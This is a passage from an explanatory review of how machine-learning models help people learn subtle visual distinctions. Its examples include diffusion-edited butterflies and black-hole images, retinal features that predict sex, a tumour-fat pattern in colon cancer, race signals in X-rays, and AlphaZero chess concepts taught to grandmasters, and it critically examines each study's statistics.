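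To find out whether the boxes could teach people, Goyal and colleagues asked 26 graduate students in machine learning to tell apart pairs of species labelled Alpha and Bravo. Each student did about six sessions, with nine training pictures and five test pictures per session. When students made a mistake in training, they saw a plain message that they were wrong, a heatmap, or the two boxes.

Average test scores were 71.1% with the plain message, 74.3% with heatmaps and 78.8% with the boxes. The order is encouraging, but the evidence is weak. The boxes' advantage over the plain message was significant only at the 87% confidence level, below the usual 95%, and their advantage over heatmaps only at 51%. In a follow-up with nine people who knew nothing about machine learning, scores were 61.7% without explanations and 72.4% with the boxes.

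### How DIFFusion edits a photograph

Two birds rarely hold the same pose, so a patch from one often looks wrong on the other. *Teaching Humans Subtle Differences with DIFFusion* (Chiquier, Avrech and colleagues, 2025) introduces DIFFusion, a method that redraws the whole picture instead. It is meant to turn a monarch butterfly into a viceroy, its look-alike, without changing the pose or the flower.

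The method uses a diffusion model, an image generator that starts with random noise and removes it over many steps. Each step follows the formula

xₜ₋₁ = μ(xₜ, c) + σₜzₜ

Here xₜ is the current noisy picture, and μ is the model's estimate of a slightly cleaner version. The model then adds a little fresh noise, zₜ, with strength σₜ. The embedding c is a list of numbers that specifies what the picture should contain. DIFFusion computes it by running a photograph through CLIP.

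To edit a photograph of a monarch, the program first inverts it. It makes a series of copies with more and more noise, then rearranges the formula to find the zₜ that would lead from each copy to the next cleaner one:

zₜ = (xₜ₋₁ − μ(xₜ, c)) / σₜ

The results are called noise maps. Running the model again with these maps and the same embedding reproduces the original photograph, so the maps preserve much of what is specific to that picture.

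Next, the program averages the embeddings of the viceroy photographs in the training set and subtracts the average for the monarchs. It adds a multiple of this difference to the embedding of the photograph:

ĉ = c + ω × (viceroy average − monarch average)

The number ω sets the strength of the shift, and Chiquier and colleagues used ω = 2 for the butterflies. Finally, the model regenerates the picture from the saved noise maps, with ĉ in place of c. It can skip the noisiest steps to stay closer to the original. The result looks like the same butterfly with the black line across the wing that viceroys have and monarchs lack.

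Nobody has to describe the difference or find matching pairs of photographs. For most of the six picture collections tested, the edits stopped getting closer to the originals after about 50 training pictures per class. The model needed some extra training on butterflies, which raised the share of butterfly edits that changed the answer of a set of test classifiers from 31% to 100%.

### Three minutes of study

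Chiquier and colleagues tested the edits on three groups of ten people. One task was to tell monarchs from viceroys. The other was to tell apart simulated pictures of gas around a black hole, made under two physical assumptions known as MAD and SANE. The researchers say astronomers had no established description of how the two kinds of picture differ.

All three groups studied for three minutes. The first group looked at a folder of ordinary labelled pictures. The other two groups spent one minute on that folder and two minutes on videos in which a picture changed from one class to the other, in both directions. One group's videos came from the best rival editing method and the other's from DIFFusion. Each person then labelled 50 new pictures, 25 from each class.

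| Study material | Black holes | Butterflies |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary pictures only | 78.6% | 61.6% |
| Videos from the best rival method | 77.2% | 62.8% |
| Videos from DIFFusion | 90.8% | 87.8% |

These are large gains for three minutes of study, and both were statistically significant. Scores in the DIFFusion group also varied less. Nine of its ten members scored above 80% on the butterflies, while the standard deviation among people who saw only ordinary pictures was 22.8 percentage points. The rival method's videos didn't help at all, so movement alone doesn't explain the improvement.

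The size of the gains is uncertain because each group had only ten participants, all student volunteers. A rough calculation from the published averages and standard deviations gives 95% confidence intervals of 2 to 22 percentage points for the black holes and 9 to 43 for the butterflies.

The study also had no group that learned a rule in words. This is a serious gap for butterflies, because entomologists already use the line on the viceroy's wing to identify it. People who read about that line for ten seconds might have scored as well as those who watched the videos. The experiment shows that people can learn a difference from pictures without words, but it doesn't show that a rule in words would have failed.

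The black holes are a better test because there was no ready-made rule to read. Even so, comparing a picture with its edited version soon helped the researchers put the difference into words, much as Carlson's circles had helped Biederman and Shiffrar. On the project page for *Teaching Humans Subtle Differences with DIFFusion*, they write that SANE pictures have more uniform wisps and MAD pictures have a more prominent photon ring, the bright ring around the dark centre.

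*L-WISE* (Talbot, Kreiman and colleagues, 2024) tested a related idea on a larger scale, with 521 people recruited online across all its experiments. Its program alters training pictures to raise a classifier's score for the correct class. The classifier is trained to resist small, misleading changes to pixels, because edits based on one like this tend to look meaningful to people. The edits are strong at first and gradually disappear. The program also starts with pictures that already score highly, since people find those easier too.

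In the final test, people sorted unaltered pictures into four categories, so guessing would give 25%. Those who had trained with the full method identified 60% of moths, compared with 47% for people who had trained on ordinary pictures. For skin lesions, the figures were 47% and 38%. Edits may not be essential, though, because people who trained on unedited pictures chosen for being easy, in shuffled order, scored 58% on moths and 45% on lesions, the same as people who trained with edits alone. A well-chosen set of clear photographs might also have closed part of the gap in the DIFFusion study.

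### Two grasses and their backgrounds

DIFFusion's edits show how two sets of pictures differ on average. They don't explain why a particular classifier gave its answer, because the shift from one class to the other comes only from the averages of CLIP embeddings. If a classifier recognised viceroys by their heads alone, DIFFusion would still draw the line on the wing. In the experiments, classifiers helped to choose how strong an edit should be and to check that it had worked.

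The average difference may reflect the background rather than the animal or plant. A simplified embedding might have only two numbers, one for the shape of a grass and one for the dampness of the background. If the averages for two species are (1, 5) and (4, 5), the difference is (3, 0), and the edit changes only the plant. But if the second species usually grows in wetter places, its average might be (4, 9). The difference is then (3, 4), and the edit changes the background more than the plant.

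Chiquier and colleagues found this problem with two real grasses. Squirreltail grows in dry climates and Canada wild rye in humid ones, and edits from the first to the second changed the background more than the plant. Edits from dachshunds to corgis mostly changed the dog, even though the training pictures showed one breed in jungle and the other in desert. The researchers suggest that dogs stand out from their surroundings more clearly than grasses do.

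A person who studied the grass edits could learn to look for damp ground and do well on test photographs from the same collection, but fail in a botanical garden where both species grow in the same bed. A test of whether someone recognises the plant should break the link between plant and background. In the skin lesion photographs, strong edits by Talbot and colleagues turned benign moles into smooth, uniform blobs, which are easy to distinguish from melanomas but hide how varied benign moles are. The collection also consists mostly of pale skin, so the edits might teach people to recognise melanoma only on pale skin.

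An engineer who wants to know what a classifier relies on needs a different kind of edit. In *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations*, Kelly, Yaacov and colleagues (2026) object that methods with a separate image generator explain one black box with another. A change in the picture may reflect what the generator learned about realistic scans, even if it has no effect on the classifier. Their program uses no generator. For a brain scan classified as healthy, it finds the most similar scan classified as having a tumour, along with the pixels that were enough to produce that classification. It then moves a small area of the healthy scan towards those pixel values until the classification changes. The result may look nothing like a real tumour. That would show an engineer a weakness in the classifier, but a medical student shouldn't learn from such an image.

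Edits that come from the classifier itself can still mislead people. *Do Users Benefit From Interpretable Vision?* (Sixt, Schuessler and colleagues, 2022) used a network that can run in reverse, so it both classifies pictures and generates the edited versions. The pictures showed two kinds of imaginary animal made of blocks, which differed in the position of their legs. The researchers also made colour a clue to the class, and changed one attribute at a time to confirm that the network relied on colour. Participants saw either edited pictures or only a grid of ordinary pictures sorted by the network's score, then judged which of five attributes mattered to the network.

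Of the 240 participants, 192 gave usable answers. Those who saw edits were right 84.5% of the time and those who saw the grid 80.8%, not a significant difference. The edits made the colour clue easier to find, with 82.3% of people noticing it, compared with 59.2% for the grid. But only 79.0% of those who saw edits correctly said that the background was irrelevant, compared with 95.8% for the grid. The background had shifted slightly in the edited pictures, less than a tenth as much as the legs, and some participants took this to mean that it mattered.

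### Which rule do the examples teach?

Even accurate examples leave the learner to work out the rule. The philosopher W. V. O. Quine illustrated the problem with a linguist who hears someone say "gavagai" as a rabbit runs past. The word could mean "rabbit", "animal" or something about the way the rabbit moves.

People use the range of examples to judge how broadly a word applies. Vera (2026), in *Visual Similarity in Adult Word Extension and Artificial Word Learning*, reanalysed experiments in which 520 adults learned made-up words from pictures. After three examples of one narrow kind, such as three Dalmatians, people applied the new word to only 1.1% of the pictures that shared just a broad category, such as animals, with the examples. After three varied examples, such as three different animals, they applied it to 77.5%. Visual similarity, as measured by image networks, predicted some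 of people's choices but couldn't account for this difference. A teacher who shows only smooth, uniform moles as examples of benign ones may therefore teach people that other moles aren't benign.

*What Makes a Gavagai?*, by Ogata, Nishimura and Nakashima (2026), sets out the ambiguity more formally. A rule is a set of attributes that a picture must have, and any rule that fits the positive example but none of the negative ones is still possible. Suppose a learner sees one jaguar, with the attributes "spotted", "stocky" and "green background". Any one, any two, or all three could be the rule, so there are 2³ − 1 = 7 possibilities.

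A negative example, such as a leopard that is spotted and has a green background but isn't stocky, rules out "spotted", "green background" and the combination of the two. All four remaining rules include "stocky". An edited picture is valuable because it can also serve as a negative example that differs from the original in only one way. But if the edit also replaces the green background, the negative example shares only the spots with the original. It then rules out only "spotted", and the learner could still conclude that jaguars are animals with green backgrounds.

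Negative examples can't remove every unwanted condition from a learner's rule. Someone who has seen one jaguar, photographed against a green background, may look for pictures that are spotted, stocky and green. Any picture that fits this rule also fits the rule "spotted and stocky", so a negative example that eliminates the longer rule eliminates the shorter one too. The learner needs to see a second jaguar against a background that isn't green. A chess player who studies a program's moves without commentary faces a similar ambiguity, since many ideas may fit the same few positions.

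Ogata and colleagues tested vision-language models on such problems, using one positive example and a few negative ones. In one set of pictures, they combined animal shapes with unusual textures and patterns, and made one of these properties the rule. Gemini 4 Argon scored 0.748 on a scale where guessing gives 0.5. Its score rose to 0.904 when the instructions added that the rule concerned only shape, only texture or only pattern. GPT-6.1 Terra improved from 0.714 to 0.886. In a second set, the models had to recognise newly described species, and both scored only about 0.76 when the negative examples came from the same genus.

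People may not learn as these models do, but the instruction sheet for chicks gave the novices a similar hint. They learned from it where to find the bump and that its shape mattered, so they could ignore everything else in the sketches. Nobody could have written such a hint for the black holes before the edits drew attention to the wisps and the ring.

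## Features in medical images that doctors had not noticed

Eye doctors have examined the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye, since the mid-19th century, but they did not know that men's and women's retinas look different. Unlike the black hole researchers, they were not aware that they had two kinds of picture to tell apart.

### Predicting sex from the back of the eye

In *Predicting Cardiovascular Risk Factors from Retinal Fundus Photographs using Deep Learning* (2017), Poplin, Varadarajan and colleagues trained networks on retinal photographs from 284,335 patients to estimate risk factors for heart disease, such as age, blood pressure, smoking and sex. The networks predicted sex with an AUC of 0.97 in two separate groups of patients. One group was mostly white and British, and the other was mostly Hispanic, with diabetes in most patients.

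The AUC (area under the curve) is the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen man a higher score for "male" than a randomly chosen woman. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ordering gives 1. Suppose three men score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4, and three women score 0.6, 0.2 and 0.1. The man has the higher score in eight of the nine possible man-woman pairs, so the AUC is 0.89. But if the model answers "male" for every score above 0.5, it is right about only four of the six people. An AUC of 0.97 therefore doesn't mean that 97% of the answers are correct, although some later papers quote it that way.

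Korot, Pontikos and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting sex from retinal fundus photographs using automated deep learning*, repeated the task with a Google service that builds networks without programming. They trained a network on 173,819 photographs from UK Biobank, a large British health study. On other photographs from the same study, its AUC was 0.93 and its accuracy was 86.5%. Its accuracy fell to 78.6% on 252 photographs from Moorfields Eye Hospital in London, for which always answering "female" would have scored 54%.

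Most of that fall came from diseased eyes. Accuracy was 69.4% on the 108 Moorfields photographs in which disease affected the fovea, the small pit in the retina that gives the sharpest vision. On the other 144 it was 85.4%, close to the original result even though the hospital used a different camera. The network also got 77.0% right on 714 UK Biobank photographs whose quality was too poor for specialists to grade, so whatever it relies on can still be detected in quite blurred images.

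The accuracy of predicting sex from retinal images varies with the patients and the type of image. In *Assessment of patient specific information in the wild on fundus photography*, Munk, Kurmann and colleagues (2021) reached an AUC of only 0.80 with photographs from a mixed group of clinic patients, and 0.90 with three-dimensional scans of the retina. Part of the difference between the sexes may therefore lie in the thickness of the retina's layers, which a flat photograph shows indirectly at best.

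### Where the heatmaps pointed

Poplin and colleagues showed three ophthalmologists 100 heatmaps for each risk factor, without telling them what the maps were meant to explain. For sex, the doctors agreed that 78% of the maps highlighted the optic disc (the pale spot where the optic nerve leaves the eye), 71% highlighted blood vessels, and 50% highlighted nothing specific. Many maps fit more than one description, so most of the retina's visible structures remained possible cues to sex. The maps also came from separate, smaller, less accurate networks, and the network with the AUC of 0.97 may have used other regions.

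Betzler, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Gender Prediction for a Multiethnic Population via Deep Learning*, came closer to testing what their heatmaps showed. Their networks, trained in Singapore, reached an AUC of 0.87 on single retinal photographs and 0.94 when they combined all of a person's photographs. The heatmaps consistently marked the optic disc, and the AUC fell to 0.69 on 649 photographs in which the disc was out of frame.

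This supports the heatmaps, but photographs that miss the disc show the outer part of the retina, so they may miss other useful features too. Photographs of the outer retina in general had lower AUCs (0.85 for younger people and 0.76 for older ones), even though most of them included the disc. An AUC of 0.69 is also still well above chance, so the disc can't be the only source of information.

Korot and colleagues' evidence is also mixed. The errors on eyes with foveal disease suggest that the fovea matters, but the heatmaps mostly marked the optic nerve and the large vessels. As with the foxes, knowing the region did not show whether its size, shape or colour made the difference.

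### Measuring features that already had names

In 2020, Yamashita and colleagues took a different approach. They measured features that eye doctors could already describe, such as how oval the disc is, the angles of the main vessels, and the amounts of red, green and blue around the disc. They then combined the measurements in a regression, which gives each measurement x a weight β, adds up the products into a total s, and turns the total into a probability, 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ). The method chooses the weights that maximise

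log-likelihood − λ(β₁² + β₂² + β₃² + …)

The log-likelihood is higher when the correct answers get higher probabilities. The second term penalises large weights so that the formula is less likely to fit chance patterns in a small sample, and λ sets the size of the penalty.

With photographs of 111 young adults, the AUC was 0.78. *Three-year changes in sex judgment using color fundus parameters*, a later study from the same research programme, reports that the women's optic discs were more oval, their retinas had more green and blue, and one of the main arteries ran closer to the fovea. Anyone with the photographs can check these claims without a neural network.

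But the researchers had tested about 40 measurements on the same photographs. Even if men and women didn't differ in any of them, a 5% significance threshold would produce about two false findings on average. Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues criticise Yamashita and colleagues for not correcting for this in their 2023 study, *Artificial intelligence, explainability, and the scientific method*. They add that the measurements came from clinical knowledge, so nobody knew whether the networks used the same features.

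Dieck, Ibarra and colleagues (2020) started from a network instead, in a reply with the same title as Yamashita's paper, *Factors in Color Fundus Photographs That Can Be Used by Humans*. Their network was right 82.9% of the time. They moved a grey square across 120 photographs and recorded how the network's score changed. Covering the area around the disc strongly changed the score in 80% of the photographs, and covering the centre of the macula, the area around the fovea, did so in about half.

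Dieck and colleagues then tested several explanations, including one based on the X chromosome. Most women have two X chromosomes, and each cell switches one off, which might produce a patchwork in the retina that men lack. Women with Turner syndrome have only one X chromosome, so a network that relied on the patchwork should often classify their photographs as male. The network classified 33 of 36 photographs from people with the syndrome as female, so the researchers rejected this explanation. They also marked the fovea and the optic disc in 15,000 photographs, but the size and position of these marks overlapped too much between the sexes to be useful.

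Dieck and colleagues examined hundreds of photographs that the network had classified correctly and confidently. They noticed the angles between the vessels near the optic disc, and measurements confirmed that these angles correlate with sex. Yamashita and colleagues had found a similar feature by starting from anatomy, which makes the result more credible. Dieck and colleagues did not find the difference in colour, probably because they had evened out the colours before training. A network trained on unprocessed photographs may well use that difference.

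### From fourteen guesses to five differences

Delavari and colleagues used a network's heatmaps to form hypotheses to test on new eyes. They trained the network to classify sex from 3,306 photographs of healthy eyes, and it reached AUCs of 0.66 and 0.73 on two test sets. They also used a program that altered photographs to raise the network's score for "male" or "female". The "male" versions gained thick, tube-like structures resembling vessels, and their optic discs had sharper edges.

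From these pictures, the researchers made 14 predictions, for example that men have a larger disc, a darker ring around it, and more branches in their vessels. They defined a measurement for each prediction. For the ring, a program finds the edge of the disc and averages the brightness in a band around it. Another program traces the vessels and counts their branches. The measurements don't use any part of the sex classifier.

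They tested all 14 predictions on 100 new photographs. By their own figures, ten passed, but they retested only nine, leaving out how much of the macula the vessels cover. The final test used 400 more photographs, and this time they corrected for the number of tests. The table gives the differences between men and women in standard deviations.

| Measurement | First 100 photographs | Next 400 photographs | Confirmed? |
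| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Number of vessel branches | 1.07 | 0.27 | Yes |
| Number of points in the vessel network | 0.98 | 0.30 | Yes |
| Total length of vessels | 0.79 | 0.21 | Yes |
| Area covered by vessels, upper quarter on the temple side | 0.61 | 0.19 | Yes |
| Brightness of the ring around the disc | 0.35 | 0.24 | Yes |
| Size of the disc | 0.71 | 0.12 | No |
| Area covered by vessels, whole photograph | 0.59 | 0.01 | No |
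| Radius of the vessel-free zone at the fovea | 0.55 | 0.02 | No |
| Area covered by vessels, lower quarter on the temple side | 0.51 | 0.05 | No |

All nine differences shrank, as expected when researchers keep only the results that looked large in a small sample. After the first test, it would have been natural to teach doctors about the larger disc, but the second test gave no good evidence for it.

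The confirmed differences are small. If the measurements follow bell curves, a difference of 0.30 standard deviations means that a random man's vessel network has more points than a random woman's in about 58% of pairs. Three of the five confirmed measurements also largely overlap, since a network with more branches tends to have more points and greater length. Two of the five barely reached statistical significance, with corrected p-values of 0.045 and 0.048. The 500 photographs came from 367 people, and treating photographs of the same person as independent can make p-values too small.

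Delavari and colleagues have good evidence that men's and women's retinas differ in these ways, but weaker evidence that their network relied on the differences. They could test the second claim by brightening the ring or erasing some vessel branches in a photograph and checking whether the network's output changes.

### Teaching the difference to doctors

Twenty-six ophthalmologists and 31 people with no experience of retinal photographs took part in the last stage of the study. They saw 100 pairs of photographs, one from a man and one from a woman, and tried to pick the man's. After about 15 minutes of training, with a short presentation of the differences and 50 practice pairs with feedback, they took the test again.

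| Group | Before training | After training |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ophthalmologists | 51.6% | 65.9% |
| Novices | 52.0% | 66.2% |

The ophthalmologists did no better than guessing at first, and learned no more than the novices did. Delavari and colleagues compare the task with chick sexing, and suggest that in both, finding the feature is harder than learning to use it. But every participant received both the presentation and the practice, so the experiment can't show how much the descriptions contributed.

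An AUC describes the task of choosing the man from a random pair, so the participants' 66% is comparable to the network's AUCs of 0.66 and 0.73. Delavari and colleagues conclude that people may have learned everything the team had extracted from the network. But 66% is far below 0.97. Ipek Oruç, who led the research, says in Vancouver Coastal Health Research Institute's *Novel AI model explains retinal sex difference* (2024) that there are more differences to discover.

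Dieck and colleagues had less success with an online quiz. They taught people to look at the vessel angles, gave them 50 practice photographs with feedback, and tested them on 50 more. The 210 participants averaged 54%, and again ophthalmologists did no better than others. Part of the gap between the two studies arises because judging one photograph is harder than comparing two. Under the usual bell-curve assumptions, someone who gets 66% of pairs right would get about 61% of single photographs right.

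### A sex index, and eyes with diabetes

Yamashita's group later applied its regression to 1,653 healthy eyes of people aged 40 or over on the Japanese island of Kumejima. The regression combines 42 measurements of the fundus (the back of the eye) into a "fundus sex index" between 0 and 1. Men averaged 0.35 and women 0.64. The researchers report an accuracy of 80.4%, but this appears to be an AUC, since the averages and their spread correspond to an AUC of about 0.81.

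The index is easy to calculate, but it isn't clear what it measures beyond sex. Yamashita, Asaoka and colleagues (2024) compared it with height in *Relationship between fundus sex index obtained using color fundus parameters*. The correlation was −0.40 among all participants, so people with a more "masculine" index tended to be taller, but it was 0.01 among men alone and −0.04 among women alone. The overall correlation existed only because men are taller than women on average. The index correlated weakly with eyeball length within each sex, at −0.12 for men and −0.13 for women.

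Smoking followed the same pattern as height. In *Association between fundus sex index and hypertension, diabetes mellitus, and smoking* (2026), smokers had a more masculine index overall, but not within either sex. Women with high blood pressure or diabetes had a more feminine index. However, only 27 women had diabetes, and when the researchers analysed all the factors together, only sex was still related to the index. The researchers suggest that men in professions such as nursing might have more feminine retinas, but the study offers no evidence for this. Calling the index a measure of "femininity" makes such guesses tempting, although it is only a weighted sum of angles, colours and the shape of the optic disc.

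In *AI-Assisted identification of sex-specific patterns in diabetic retinopathy using retinal fundus images* (2025), Delavari and colleagues trained neural networks to identify a patient's sex from photographs of retinas damaged by diabetes. They chose 2,967 photographs so that the men and women were similar in age, ethnicity, blood sugar and severity of disease. One network reached an AUC of 0.72, and another that had first learned to tell the sexes apart in healthy eyes reached 0.75. The heatmaps marked similar regions for both sexes in healthy eyes, but in diabetic eyes they marked the macula in women and the optic disc and outer vessels in men.

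From this, the researchers suggest that women may be at higher risk of swelling in the macula, and men at higher risk of the advanced stage in which new blood vessels grow. They state that the maps don't show which features or signs of disease the network uses. Like the earlier study after its second phase, this one has a hypothesis that it hasn't tested.

The researchers can't answer the question from these photographs because they matched men and women for severity, which removed most of any difference in how often each sex reaches the advanced stage. A better test would be to follow men and women with diabetes over time and count how many develop each complication. This wouldn't require a network or a heatmap, and the result could change how doctors monitor their patients.

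### A pattern in colon cancer

In *Interpretable survival prediction for colorectal cancer using deep learning*, Wulczyn, Steiner and colleagues (2021) trained a network on tissue slides from 3,652 cases to predict which patients would die of their cancer. Its AUCs for five-year survival were 0.70 and 0.69 in two other groups of patients, and its predictions added information beyond nine factors that doctors already record.

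Known factors such as the tumour's grade and spread explained only 18% of the variation in the network's scores. The researchers therefore used a second network to group small, similar-looking patches of the slides. The amount of each group in a slide explained 73 to 80% of the variation. In the group most strongly associated with high risk, known as the tumour adipose feature, clusters of abnormal tumour cells lay next to fat. People could recognise this feature in patches with 87 to 95.5% accuracy, and it predicted survival on its own.

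L'Imperio and colleagues later had pathologists learn the feature from examples and score it by eye in other patients. Patients whose tumours had the feature tended to die sooner, even after the researchers adjusted for the stage of the cancer. Adjusting for stage matters because fat surrounds the bowel wall, so a tumour that touches the fat has usually grown further.

Pathologists studying slides without a network had also described direct contact between tumour and fat cells as a warning sign. Reitsam, Grosser and colleagues (2024) combined this work with the deep learning research in *Converging deep learning and human-observed tumor-adipocyte interaction as a biomarker*. *Deep learning-based H&E-derived risk scores in colorectal cancer* (2026) examined over 4,000 patients from four international groups and found such contact more often in tumours that deep learning had rated high-risk.

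The retinal and cancer researchers took much the same steps. They used a network to narrow down where to look, described what they saw there, and defined it so that someone could score it without the network. Then they compared the scores with a fact that didn't depend on the network, such as the patient's sex or date of death. NUS College of Design and Engineering's *An explainable AI framework for scientific discovery and high-stakes applications* (2026) describes a proposal to offer other sciences a similar step-by-step method.

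The cancer researchers had the advantage that a single pattern in a small patch of tissue was closely related to the network's score, and pathologists could compare many examples of it side by side. The retinal differences found so far are weak tendencies spread over the whole eye, so a person who learns them all still makes many mistakes.

### Race in X-rays

Researchers have searched medical scans for a feature that reveals a patient's race and have not found one. Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022), in *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, trained networks to predict whether patients had described themselves as Black, white or, where there were enough Asian patients, Asian. AUCs were 0.91 to 0.99 for X-rays, 0.87 to 0.96 for chest CT scans and 0.81 for mammograms. The chest X-ray networks also worked on patients from other hospitals. Radiologists generally believe that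 they can't tell a patient's race from such images.

Gichoya and colleagues define race as a social, political and legal category. An image does not show what defines race, just as it does not show an ambulance's use, so the network must rely on cues correlated with race. The researchers tried to predict race from the obvious cues alone, without the image. They also removed cues to see whether the network could still predict race from the image.

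| Possible cue | Test | AUC for Black patients |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Body build | Body mass index alone | 0.55 |
| Breast density | Density and age, without the mammogram | 0.61 |
| Disease | Diagnoses alone | 0.61 at most |
| Several together | Age, sex, disease and body build | 0.65 at most |
| Disease | X-rays with no abnormal finding | 0.95 |
| Bone density | X-rays with the brightest areas clipped | 0.96 and 0.945 |

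None of these cues comes close to explaining the results for chest X-rays. However, a network trained on patients with an equal distribution of diseases reached only 0.75, so disease may contribute more than the other tests suggest. Balancing the patients could also have lowered the score by leaving fewer images for training.

The researchers also tried to find where in the image the information was. They divided chest X-rays into nine squares, and removing any one of them made little difference to the model's performance. In most cases, the model did nearly as well with a single square as with the whole image. Covering the areas marked by heatmaps lowered the AUC, but never below 0.67. The model could also still make the prediction when the broad shapes were filtered out and only fine detail was left, even when the radiologists on the team could no longer tell that the picture was an X-ray.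 There was therefore no particular area to describe and measure, unlike with the fat beside the tumours.

Duffy, Clarke and colleagues (2022), in *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging*, offer a partial explanation based on ultrasound videos of the heart. Their networks predicted sex and age well but race poorly, with AUCs between 0.54 and 0.74 depending on the hospital and group. They then made sex a clue to race in the training data. When every white patient was male and every other patient female, the AUC for race approached that for sex. Predicting race from patients' other illnesses alone gave an AUC of 0.62, as good as the network trained at the same hospital.

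A network may thus predict race by recognising things that are unevenly distributed between groups, including the effects of unequal health care. This plausibly explains the results for heart videos. In chest X-rays, however, the measured factors together reached only 0.65, while the networks reached over 0.95, so if the networks rely on such factors, some of them must be unmeasured. Duffy and colleagues don't claim that their result applies to other kinds of scan. Velichkovska, Gjoreski and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in vital signs?*, found that models can also learn race or ethnicity from vital signs alone.

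The worry is that networks built to find disease in X-rays may also pick up information about race, which hospitals have little reason to predict. In *Reading Race*, an earlier version of the study, Banerjee, Bhimireddy and colleagues (2021) trained a probe to predict race from a network that had learned to detect disease in chest X-rays, and the probe reached an AUC of 0.86. Some of the same researchers had already found in separate work that networks for diagnosing chest X-rays wrongly class Black and female patients as healthy more often than white and male ones.

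Like the probes for what objects are used for, this result shows that the information is available, but not that the network uses it in a diagnosis. Gichoya and colleagues go somewhat beyond their evidence when they write that models appear to use it to produce different outcomes. But if a network did use it, a radiologist checking its answers against the scan would have no way to notice. Removing the information doesn't look promising, since it was still detectable after nearly everything the researchers did to the images.

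They recommend checking the results instead, by recording patients' race and comparing a model's errors between groups. If a model misses more cases of pneumonia in Black patients than in white ones, counting the missed cases in each group will reveal this, even if nobody finds out what in the X-rays is responsible.

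## Teaching AlphaZero's unnamed chess ideas to grandmasters

Nobody has isolated what in an X-ray reveals race, so radiologists have nothing to study. In chess, researchers have isolated unnamed patterns in a network's activity and tested whether some of the world's best players could learn them from examples. A chess position isn't a photograph, but players can see the whole board, so they don't miss an idea for lack of information. They also have many words for recurring patterns, such as "fork" and "pin", so an idea they have no word for may well be new to them.

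AlphaZero is a DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself. Its neural network evaluates positions and suggests moves, and a search follows the promising moves several turns ahead. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022), in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, found many strong correspondences between human chess concepts and the network's activity, although the network had never seen a human game. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, looked for concepts in the network that people don't share.

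### Finding a concept without a label

Schut and colleagues represent a concept as a direction in the network's activity, given by a list of weights, v, with one weight for each number in a layer. Multiplying each number in a position's activity, z, by its weight and adding the products gives v·z, which measures how strongly the concept is present. The two layers they used have 16,384 numbers each.

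To find the weights, a program compares the sequence of moves that AlphaZero's search chose with a worse sequence that it also explored. It looks for the v with the smallest total of absolute weights that satisfies

v·z⁺ₜ ≥ v·z⁻ₜ at every step t

where z⁺ is the activity along the chosen sequence and z⁻ the activity along the worse one. Keeping the total small forces most weights to zero. Suppose the activity had only three numbers, (2, 5, 1) after the better move and (2, 3, 4) after the worse one. The weights (0, 1, 0) give 5 and 3, so the second number is enough to separate them. (The rule needs some margin in practice, since a list of zeros would satisfy it too.) If the plan is to avoid something, such as losing a piece, the program reverses the inequality. It also adds worse sequences that branch off later, so that fewer vectors fit by accident.

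The researchers took positions from AlphaZero's games and kept those in which two versions of the program disagreed about the best move. The versions were 75 rating points apart, so the stronger one would be expected to score about 61% against the other. This selection favours ideas that AlphaZero learned late in its training.

### Teachable and new

Many vectors found this way represent familiar ideas or apply to just one position, so Schut and colleagues filtered them twice.

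The first filter keeps concepts that another network can learn. For each vector, the program collects puzzles, which are positions where the same weights again favour AlphaZero's chosen sequence over a worse one. An earlier version of AlphaZero, which picks the final version's move in fewer than 20% of these puzzles, serves as the student. It trains on some of the puzzles and is tested on the rest. The researchers compare its results with those of a student trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games. This filter eliminated 97.6% of the vectors.

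Students that trained on a concept's puzzles learned much faster. However, they also improved more on random positions than the students that trained on random positions, so part of what they learned was general, perhaps because the puzzles were better study material.

The second filter is meant to keep concepts that are missing from human games. The researchers ran positions from grandmasters' games and from AlphaZero's games through the network and extracted a set of basic directions from each. They kept a concept only if AlphaZero's set reconstructed its vector better than the human set did, regardless of how many directions were used. This removed another 27.1%, so about 17 of every 1,000 original vectors would pass both filters. These concepts are "new" only in the sense that they fit a sample of AlphaZero's games better than a sample of human games, and some player may already have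 had the same idea.

### A bishop's detour

In one puzzle, a grandmaster put a bishop on the square e3, a natural developing move. AlphaZero first moves the bishop to g5, tempting Black to attack it with a pawn, and then retreats it to e3. The pawn's advance leaves Black's king more exposed, so a few moves later White can safely give up the queen for a knight and a bishop, which by the usual count is nine points for six. If the pawn had stayed where it was, the same sacrifice would lose.

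In another puzzle for the same concept, AlphaZero makes a quiet queen move that prepares to sacrifice a pawn in front of White's own king. Schut and colleagues suggest that the concept involves using the opponent's weaknesses for long-term and preventive purposes, often by improving where the pieces stand. They admit that what the puzzles have in common may not be obvious. Their description would fit a lot of strong chess, and a player given only this description could hardly use it to pick out these positions.

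They also compared the vector with vectors for known ideas and found links to gaining space and recapturing pieces. These links relate the concept to familiar ones but don't define it.

### Four grandmasters

The four participants had all won world championship titles. Each worked on three or four concepts. They first solved puzzles without help, then studied AlphaZero's solutions to those puzzles, and finally solved new puzzles for the same concepts. Each phase had four puzzles per concept. Nobody named or explained the concepts to them.

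| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after | Change in percentage points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +42 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 | +25 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +17 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 | +9 |

Schut and colleagues give the fourth player a gain of 6 points, which is right if the missing sixteenth puzzle counts as unsolved. The players' combined score rose from 25% to 47%. They improved on 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed level on 3 and got worse on 2.

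The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a published standard error of 0.12. That error is too small to fit the other published figures. Eight gains, three ties and two losses, with a net gain of 11 puzzles, imply a standard error of at least 0.32 across the concepts. An error of 0.12 would put the result far beyond chance. With the larger error, the gain may still be real, but the evidence for it is much weaker.

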